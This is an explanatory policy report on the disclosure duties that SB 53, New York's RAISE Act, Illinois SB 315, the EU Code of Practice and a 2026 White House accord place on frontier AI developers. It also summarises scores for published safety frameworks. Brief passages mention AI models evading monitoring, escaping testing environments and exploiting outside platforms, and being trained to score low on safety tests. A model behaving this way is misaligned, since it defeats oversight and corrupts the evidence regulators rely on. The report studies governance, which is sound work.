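# Public consultation and disclosure duties for AI developers' safety boards and published safety frameworks

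## What developers must publish, and who oversees safety inside them

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers and many of these companies think such models could eventually cause disasters, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping their developer's control. Outsiders get most of their information about how a company tests for these risks, and who inside it can stop a release, from the company itself. Since 2025, several laws and agreements have set rules for this information, and some require companies to publish part of it.

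Lawmakers could impose four duties on AI developers: publishing their safety frameworks, publishing their conflict-of-interest rules, consulting the public, and disclosing their safety boards' decisions. For each duty, the question is whether it lets outsiders check and influence developers or only produces documents. So far, lawmakers have widely required developers to publish safety frameworks but have done little about the other three duties.

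### The documents and the bodies

In a published safety framework, an AI developer explains how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The first version sorted models into safety levels, and a model that reached a higher level needed stronger security and tighter safeguards before Anthropic could release it.

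A framework covers all of a company's most capable models, while a transparency report covers a single model and is published when the developer releases a new or substantially changed one. A system card, the long technical document that many companies already publish with a model, can serve as the transparency report. In the system card it published with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI described its risk tests and said it was treating the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own framework.

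A safety governance body is a board, committee, trust or named officer, inside a developer or attached to it, with formal authority over safety decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit board, for example, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can hold back a release over safety concerns. The company's 2025 memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General also refers to the committee. Outsiders can read a published framework, but they can see a committee's work only if someone decides to publish it.

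### From voluntary documents to legal duties

The first frameworks were voluntary. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in February 2025, but nobody could fine a company that broke the promise. California's legislature later assessed the results in the findings of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. It credited the major developers with making frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all developers were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient" and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same words.

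Legal duties followed within about a year. Companies that signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have had to keep a framework since August 2025. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) recounts that California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law and can be fined. The state laws list the topics a framework must cover, but the developer still writes it and chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

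### What the five instruments contain

**SB 53** has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

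The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the trained parameters), and the "internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out the rest. The company must review the framework every year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

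Any developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must publish transparency reports with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A start-up with a very large model but modest revenue therefore does not have to publish any account of catastrophic risk. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

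**The RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the original version on 19 December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced much of the act with text from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Many summaries are out of date and still describe the original version, which applied to models whose training had cost over $100 million in computing. That version also called for annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The maximum penalty is now $3 million.

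The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill S.8828, differs from California's SB 53 in a few places. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while SB 53 uses only the words "describes" and "approaches". A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may write rules adding reporting or publication requirements, a power SB 53 does not grant.

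**Illinois SB 315** takes effect in stages. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state to operate a frontier model there. The framework duty and a duty to hire an independent auditor every year both begin on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template, and the ten framework topics in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* do match California's almost word for word.

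**The EU Code of Practice** explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a lower threshold than in the American laws, and adds "harmful manipulation" to the list of risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance with the AI Act some other way. The European AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

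In some respects the Code demands more than any of the state laws. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for laboratory staff, note that the Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least twenty business days with a model before release. But signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, in METR's paraphrase. A signatory could therefore comply fully without publishing its framework, though California law requires the large American signatories to publish one anyway.

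**The White House Accord on Super Intelligence** of 29 September 2026 is a one-page document with no legal force, signed by President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agree to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. Each also agrees to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It is the only one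 of the five instruments that asks for a board-level safety committee by name, but none of its four layers involves publishing anything.

### Having a rule, telling a regulator, publishing

The accord's committee shows why the exact terms of a duty matter. A duty can require a company to have something (such as a committee or a reporting channel), to tell a regulator something, or to publish something. Only the last gives the public anything to read, though news coverage tends to call all three "transparency".

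SB 53 places three duties on large frontier developers. They must give safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously, and share those reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. They must publish their safety frameworks. They must also tell the state about the risks of models they use internally, the part the public is least likely to hear about.

A large frontier developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. The Office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. They are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot request them. The Office may pass incident reports and employees' reports on to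 the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that permits this does not mention the internal-use summaries. From 2027 the Office must also produce an annual report, and the act requires it to cover safety incidents only.

The legislature's reason, stated in the act, is that such assessments may contain information that "could threaten public safety" if disclosed. That is a fair concern about a document describing, for example, how a model got around its monitoring. But under SB 53, only deployment triggers a transparency report, and a company "deploys" a model when it makes it available to a third party. A company can therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months without publishing a report. Because the assessments are withheld, the public has only the framework's general language to go on during that time, while a few state officials read a summary.

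New York and Illinois copy the arrangement with small changes. In both states, the agency must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. New York's office may share the summaries with other parts of government. Starting in 2028, it may also include in its annual report any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The substance of the summaries could therefore reach lawmakers, though trade secrets and security details must be left out.

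Governments can also keep their side of the process confidential. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary scheme under which the federal government reviews frontier models. In September a group of advocates asked the president to release the scheme's terms, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Developers may be telling the government a great deal under the scheme, but outsiders could not read even its rules.

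### The four duties, instrument by instrument

The table covers only developers' duties to publish or consult. "Partly" means that a clause covers part of the subject or applies only under a condition. The entries for the EU Code follow METR's summary of its measures, and those for the accord follow its four layers as the press quoted them. The Illinois clause numbers come from the engrossed bill.

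| Instrument | Publish the framework | Publish conflict-of-interest rules | Consult the public | Disclose safety board decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Required (§22757.12(a)) | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Required (§1421(1)) | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audit from 1 January 2028) | Required (§10(a)) | Partly: the auditor's procedures only (§10(d)(2)(E), (d)(4)) | Not required | Not required |
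| EU Code of Practice (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Partly: a summary, where necessary (Measure 10.2) | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| White House accord (signed 29 September 2026, voluntary) | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Only Illinois has a real disclosure requirement for conflicts of interest, and it applies to the auditor. The developer and its auditor may hold no financial interest in each other. The audit report must describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts and disclose any conflicts among the people who did the work, and the developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions. No comparable rule covers the members of a developer's own safety board. The accord calls for an independent committee, which implies some view of which interests would disqualify a member, but its four layers do not commit a company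 to putting that view in writing. New York and Illinois will require privately held developers to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of them. That could help someone looking for conflicts, but the statement goes to the state, which only has to publish a list of the developers that have filed.

No state law requires developers to consult the public. The closest requirement is that a developer's transparency report include "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate" with the developer. A contact form would probably satisfy this requirement. The developer need not invite comments on a draft framework or answer any it receives. Governments have some consultation roles. California's Department of Technology must consider input from academics, industry and others when it recommends changes to the act's definitions. The federal Super Intelligence Force, which the president announced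 on 4 October, will coordinate with consumers and public interest groups, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Whether developers must disclose board decisions is slightly less clear. The state laws require the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and require the transparency report to summarize the "other steps taken" to follow the framework. If a company's framework makes committee approval one of those steps, the report should arguably mention that the committee approved. A single sentence would be enough, without the date, the reasons or any record of disagreement. The requirement also covers only released models, so a company would have no transparency report to write if a safety committee refused to release a model or allowed its use inside the company. From 2028,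 Illinois also requires the published audit report to assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. This assessment covers the powers of those staff, but not how anyone used them.

New duties could come from regulation or legislation. New York's office can already add publication requirements by regulation if it finds that they would serve safety and transparency. In principle, it could therefore require disclosure of board decisions without a new statute. Congress could also displace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft, contains its own definitions for regulating catastrophic risk from AI models. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law that codified only the accord's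 four layers would require every developer to have a board safety committee but would not require the committee to disclose its decisions.

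## What separates external scrutiny from formal compliance

Formal compliance means that the required document or procedure exists, whether or not anyone outside can use it. External scrutiny requires that outsiders can learn what matters about a developer's safety decisions, check it, and make the developer answer for it. A developer could satisfy every publication duty in these laws without making outsiders any better able to judge it. Publication may not lead to scrutiny, though people who defend disclosure laws tend to assume it will.

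### The argument in five premises

In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) examined eight American disclosure systems and described a six-step "action cycle" through which publishing information can change an organization's behavior. A government sets up a disclosure system, organizations publish new information, users notice and weigh it, users act differently, the organizations notice the change, and they respond. With restaurant hygiene grades, for instance, diners see a C in the window and eat elsewhere, and the owner cleans the kitchen.

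They also distinguish between disclosure that has an effect and disclosure that is effective. A shopper who reads a nutrition label and picks cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat has responded to the label, but that response doesn't serve Congress's goal of reducing heart disease. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a later book covering eighteen policies, found that the published information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

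Adapted to AI developers, the argument for disclosure has five premises:

1. The published content bears on the risk.
2. The content is accurate, and someone outside can check it.
3. A competent outsider reads it.
4. That outsider can impose a cost on the developer or demand an answer.
5. The developer then changes its conduct or justifies it.

Publishing makes a developer answerable when all five conditions for scrutiny are met: the content is relevant, its accuracy can be checked, someone competent reads it, someone with leverage over the developer reads it, and the developer responds.

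If each of the five conditions held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) similarly argues that failure is inherent in mandated disclosure, partly because success requires "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and readers.

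It is probably too pessimistic to assume that a document's accuracy is independent of who will read it. A company that expects a powerful expert to read its document has a reason to get the facts right. Some companies even act before their disclosures are published. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out.

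### Relevant content

Lawmakers have to decide what developers must disclose before they know which facts will matter, and there is no agreed way to measure severe AI risks. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to look for other tools when "no consensus metrics exist", when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when agencies lack the capacity to oversee the system. All three conditions fit frontier AI fairly well. The paper also suggests a ban where disclosure would leave an unacceptable hazard in place, such as mercury in food, and a risk of mass casualties seems closer to that case than to the calorie counts on food labels.

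Outsiders can hold a developer to its published commitments without a common metric. If a company names a test, a threshold and a consequence, readers can ask whether it kept to them, even if no rival uses the same test. They can't compare companies this way, and comparison is much of what makes a restaurant grade useful. But the commitments are still relevant if they concern a severe risk and are specific enough for a reader to recognize a breach.

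### Accuracy that someone can check

The developer holds the model, the test results and the logs, so when it reports that a model scored below a threshold, most readers cannot check the claim. Hospitals have a similar problem: Fung and colleagues write that disclosure of medical errors had failed partly because few people are usually present when the errors happen. A dangerous-capability test run by a small internal team also has few witnesses.

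Soon after California's SB 53 passed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. ARI said enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

Defenders can answer that the public does not have to do the checking itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, recommends whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations alongside public information. These measures work better together. For example, an employee who knows a test never took place has much more to report if the company has publicly claimed it did.

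In September 2026 California passed two laws regulating AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, American state law leaves the checking of developers mostly to insiders and to outsiders they choose to give access.

### A competent reader

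Ben-Shahar and Schneider direct most of their criticism at this premise. They mean laws that require a "discloser" to give standard information to a "disclosee" facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a borrower picking a loan, a patient told he needs prostate surgery, or a suspect under questioning. Such people mostly do not read what they get, and often do not want to make the decision at all. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book he and Schneider went on to write, Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

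In the review *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) cites the book's count of forty-nine disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing. Each new document takes attention from the ones before it.

The likely readers of a safety framework are evaluators, academics, journalists, legislative staff and rival developers, rather than home buyers. They read such documents as part of their work and get better at it, so the psychological part of the criticism applies much less to them. Bubb thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider go too far even about consumers. He would drop their presumption against disclosure and test which disclosures work.

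Some of the criticism still applies when the readers are experts. Their attention is also limited, and a few nonprofits cannot closely read every framework, revision and system card. A developer can add fifty pages with far less effort than a critic needs to analyze them.

Expert readers also have their own interests. Fung and colleagues observe that environmental groups may exaggerate a toxic threat to attract members. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for access might be tempted to understate a threat.

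### A reader with leverage

In their 2018 article *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it, and that openness achieves little for people who have no power to act on what they see. For example, according to Fung and colleagues, workplace chemical labels had little impact partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little say over their working conditions.

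Customers can punish a developer by leaving, but they have especially little reason to do so over catastrophic AI risk, because they want a capable model and bear only a small part of the risk. Most of the people who would die in an engineered pandemic, for example, are not the developer's customers.

Developers face pressure from more than their customers. Staff can resign, investors can ask questions, and large buyers can write safety terms into their contracts. California adds legal pressure by fining developers that break their frameworks. But the state cannot fine a developer for promising too little, so the fines also give developers a reason to make their commitments modest or vague.

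### A response from the developer

When a company must publish information rather than meet a safety standard that specifies what to change, it has to work out what its readers want and whether to care. Fung and colleagues call this signal "ambiguous". Companies can also respond in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. Under toxic-release reporting, some manufacturers may have replaced listed chemicals with unlisted and perhaps more toxic ones, and others changed only their estimating techniques or definitions. An AI developer might train its models to do well on the one test it reports, or keep its riskiest model for internal use, where SB 53 requires no transparency report.

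Under external scrutiny, a developer can either act on a criticism or justify not doing so. If it goes ahead despite a warning sign and explains why, critics can dispute the explanation and compare it with what happens later. The explanation has to address the actual decision, so a paragraph about the company's commitment to safety would not count.

### Decoupling

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan used the term "decoupling" for cases where an organization displays a policy but works by other rules. Organizations adopt policies, departments and procedures partly because society expects a respectable organization to have them. Following all of these to the letter would interfere with daily work, so the organization keeps its formal structure separate from the work. Decoupling lasts because people inside and outside the organization assume good faith and avoid close inspection.

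Nils Brunsson examined how organizations handle conflicting demands in his 1989 book *The Organization of Hypocrisy*. An organization that cannot satisfy everyone can satisfy some people by what it says, others by what it decides and others by what it does. Stating a policy can even make it easier to act against it, because the statement satisfies the people who wanted the policy.

Regulators and much of the public want AI developers to be cautious, while investors and customers want releases. A developer can satisfy the first group with a safety framework and the second with its release schedule, without anyone lying. The safety staff who wrote the framework may be sincere, and the product staff may plan launches without reading it. Weil and colleagues, writing about disclosure rather than organizations, likewise warn that companies may try to "appear as if they have complied".

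Even a good policy does not show an outsider whether the company follows it. Better evidence would be a case where the company acted against its commercial interest, such as by delaying a launch or deciding not to sell a model, with a record from the time showing that the policy was the reason. If a safety committee has never refused anything, the company may be very careful, or the committee may approve whatever reaches it. An outsider cannot tell which without records of the committee's decisions.

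Even a policy adopted for show has some value, because staff can quote it in internal arguments and journalists can ask the company why if it ignores the policy.

### Three gaps in disclosure law

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of disclosure law into three gaps. It covers training-data laws such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the datasets they used. It does not discuss safety frameworks, but the gaps apply to them reasonably well.

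The specification gap is the difference between the information a law's purpose requires and what the law makes companies publish. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs a way to ask about that specific book, but AB 2013 gives her only a general statement about whether the dataset includes copyrighted material. A safety framework law would have the same gap if it were meant to prevent catastrophes but required only a general description of a company's approach to them.

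The enforcement gap is the difference between a duty on paper and what anyone does to secure compliance. A company may publish nothing or publish something false. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues expect it to be enforced through a general state law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Full disclosure may also invite a copyright suit, so a company could rationally prefer to risk the penalty. For safety frameworks, this gap mainly concerns accuracy, but it also concerns leverage, since a company is unlikely to correct an error that has no consequences for it.

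Relevant and truthful information may still change nothing, a problem the paper calls the "impact gap" or "outcome gap". Readers may not understand the disclosure. Every developer may have the same bad practice, leaving customers no better alternative. Companies may also respond to the law with uninformative statements, such as listing "publicly available online content" as a data source.

The impact gap thus covers three of the five conditions: a competent reader, leverage and a response. These need different remedies. Funding more evaluators would help if nobody competent reads the frameworks, but it would not help much if developers ignore what evaluators find. In that case, a regulator would need the power to act.

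### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

Apart from any effect on the company that publishes, disclosure might be worth having because it teaches lawmakers what to require next. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by thirteen writers under Scott Singer, makes this case for SB 53.

Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because companies hold much of the expertise, California's law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. The disclosed evidence helps later lawmakers even if no developer changes its behavior in the meantime.

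The reader is now a legislature, which has more leverage than any other reader and can respond with a statute. The first two of the five conditions matter as much as before, because legislators who read vague frameworks will learn that the frameworks are vague but not which safeguards work.

Carnegie's author list also shows how small the pool of expert readers is. According to the list, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, now works at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the report before joining those companies. Cuéllar also co-led the 2025 report that first set out the "trust but verify" approach.

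ARI objects that a company can disclose everything and still do too little. In 2025 it wrote that nothing in California's SB 53 prevents a company from saying, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. ARI preferred New York's bill, which would have barred the release of models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks, but New York then replaced much of that text with California's. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, written after Illinois had also passed its law, finds no law or proposal that requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. It adds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

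This seems right about the American statutes. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the largest models to mitigate systemic risks, although signatories to the Code of Practice write their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

But whether a framework is adequate is a separate question from whether outsiders can scrutinize it. A company that admitted in its framework to doing essentially nothing would give outsiders relevant, readable and very damaging information. Few companies would admit this. A company with weak practices is more likely to hide them in a long, reassuring document, which is harder to criticize. ARI's objection matters most for officials' leverage. Without a standard of adequacy, an official who reads a plainly weak framework can complain about it but has no legal ground to demand a better one.

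California may soon supply such a standard. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The legislature has not enacted these proposals.

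Disclosure came first and standards followed about a year later, as the Carnegie writers would hope, but it is doubtful that disclosure led to the standards. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Newsom had also said in 2025 that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", a remark that ARI quotes, so he did not need a year of published frameworks to persuade him that the law fell short.

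### Two invented developers

Two hypothetical large developers, Alder and Birch, each publish a safety framework. Alder's is 200 pages long and covers all ten topics on California's list, with chapters on governance, security and testing, but Alder never states what test result would stop a release. Birch's is half a page long and commits the company to run a named biological-weapons test on every model and, whenever a model scores above 20 percent, to publish the score and its response within ten days.

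Alder has a good case that it complies with SB 53. Birch does not, because it left out most of the required topics. The five conditions give a different result.

| Condition | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant content | Touches every topic, but a reader could never identify a breach | Specific, but about one risk only |
| Accuracy that can be checked | Few claims definite enough to check | An assessor with access could rerun the test |
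| A competent reader | Needs days of expert work for little return | Needs a few minutes |
| A reader with leverage | No clear promise for the state to enforce | A missing report after a high score would break a clear promise |
| A response from the developer | Can meet any criticism with general language | Has to say what it did after a high score |

Birch does better on most rows, but it may not be the safer company. Alder's staff may be excellent, while Birch's staff may be careless about everything except one test. Birch could also have picked a threshold it expects no model to reach for years, or could train its models to score low.

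The bigger problem is that an outsider cannot tell why Birch has published no reports. If a year passes without one, Birch may have had no model score above 20 percent, may have stopped running the test, or may have had a model score above 20 percent and did not report it.

Birch could fix most of this by publishing every model's score, high or low, and letting an outside assessor confirm that the test took place. Readers could then see when a score was missing. Alder could do the same for its main risks, which would add perhaps two pages to the 200.

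## How good the published safety frameworks are

Real frameworks look more like Alder's than Birch's. They cover many topics, but developers mostly keep the freedom to decide later what to do about a dangerous model. Several groups now score the frameworks or the companies behind them, and a company's ranking depends a good deal on each group's criteria.

### Four measures of a commitment

The simplest measure of disclosure is presence, or whether the company mentions an item at all. Specificity is how precisely the company states who will do what, and when. Verifiability is whether an outsider could check whether the company did it. Evidence that the company kept its word is the hardest to establish.

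A single promise can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe to release, and promises to review and potentially update it "for continued sufficiency at least once a year". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this promise in a September report and notes that OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025.

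OpenAI clearly promised a review and set a deadline for it, which makes the promise fairly specific, although OpenAI left any update optional. The promise is hard to verify because a review that changes nothing leaves no public trace.

Seventeen months without a new version of the framework could mean that OpenAI skipped the review or found nothing to change. The second is hard to believe, because the framework still describes the company as it was before its October 2025 restructuring. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would update it.

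OpenAI's framework covers all the expected topics here, but OpenAI has not published proof that its reviews took place. It could have provided that proof by publishing a dated note, even a single line, after each review.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment. It scored the twelve developers that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit, mainly measuring what the frameworks include and how specific they are. All six researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management.

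The 65 criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which adapted risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. They fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (such as security and safeguards) and governance.

Each criterion has a checklist. To do well on "risk tolerance", for instance, a company must state the most harm it is willing to accept from each type of risk. It could express this as deaths from biological weapons and economic damage from cyberattacks, or describe a scenario.

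Scores range from 0 percent, when the company never mentions the subject, through 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, to 100 percent for an exemplary one. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups first and a second scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so companies and readers can dispute any of them.

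| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
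| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, as the researchers acknowledge. AI risk management is young, while nuclear power had decades to develop its practices. Even so, a company could score 54 percent, three times the median, by copying the best provision any rival had written on each criterion (see the last row of the table).

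Some of those provisions may have been easy to write, however. Companies outside the five leading developers have the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a lot without giving up much. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third, as the paper discloses.

### The weakest areas

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on finding risks they have not already thought of, and none scored above 10 percent. The companies test for a few familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describe no process for discovering others.

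All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will accept. xAI names a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Neither company gives a probability, so a developer that would accept a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster could publish the same definition as one that would accept only a one-in-a-million chance.

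Measures against losing control of a model were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6 percent. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. This gives outsiders nothing to assess, though it may be honest, since nobody has a proven method.

Numbers are rare elsewhere too. No company scored above 10 percent on measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to bypass them succeed. OpenAI did set a partly numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is reached when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

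Stelling and colleagues also found that companies keep discretion over the most important decisions, such as whether to pause development. Several judge their models against competitors' models. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could become acceptable because a rival had already released an equally dangerous one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued, however, that fixed thresholds could penalize a careful company while less careful competitors go ahead.

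Companies also put off deciding what their safeguards will be. OpenAI described security measures for models at its "High" capability level but left those for the "Critical" level to a later update. When it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber capability in September 2026, it had not published that update. Not For Private Gain lists the protections OpenAI adopted for Astra, including isolated testing and restricted network access, and argues that the company was improvising them. The protections may have been good, but nobody outside the company could have judged them in advance, and making that possible is much of the reason for publishing a framework.

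### What the twelve frameworks contain on governance and transparency

The median company scores 20 percent on governance, while a framework combining the best existing provisions would score 75 percent, the widest gap of any area. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so developers mostly need to adopt existing governance practices. Some of the methods needed to analyze AI risk, however, may not exist yet.

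Ten of the twelve companies explained reasonably well how they decide whether a model goes ahead. They did much worse at describing anyone independent who could challenge the decision. Only Anthropic clearly described an executive for this role, its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the researchers could not tell whether that officer makes the decisions or challenges them. Only G42 described a dedicated risk committee of managers in any detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

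Outside audits were more common but narrow. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic ran a test on schedule without assessing whether the test was good.

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, each scored 90 percent for oversight by a board committee. OpenAI's framework gives the Safety and Security Committee access to information and lets the board reverse a decision. Nine companies scored 10 percent or less on the same criterion.

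On transparency, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI each scored 75 percent for promising to publish information about their risk assessments. Google DeepMind scored 25 percent because it listed the capabilities it tracks without committing to publish results. For describing its governance structure, Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", while Microsoft scored 90 percent.

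No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression, so all of them scored zero on this item. This matters a great deal for external scrutiny, because a company that can edit or block evaluators' reports controls the best available evidence about itself.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently suit internal learning better than external accountability. Flexible language makes sense in a document that helps staff work out new methods, but California's law treats the same kind of document as a set of commitments that the state can enforce.

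### Two broader indices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more than safety. Its researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and business. One indicator in the early editions was whether the company discloses the wages it pays for data labor, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024).

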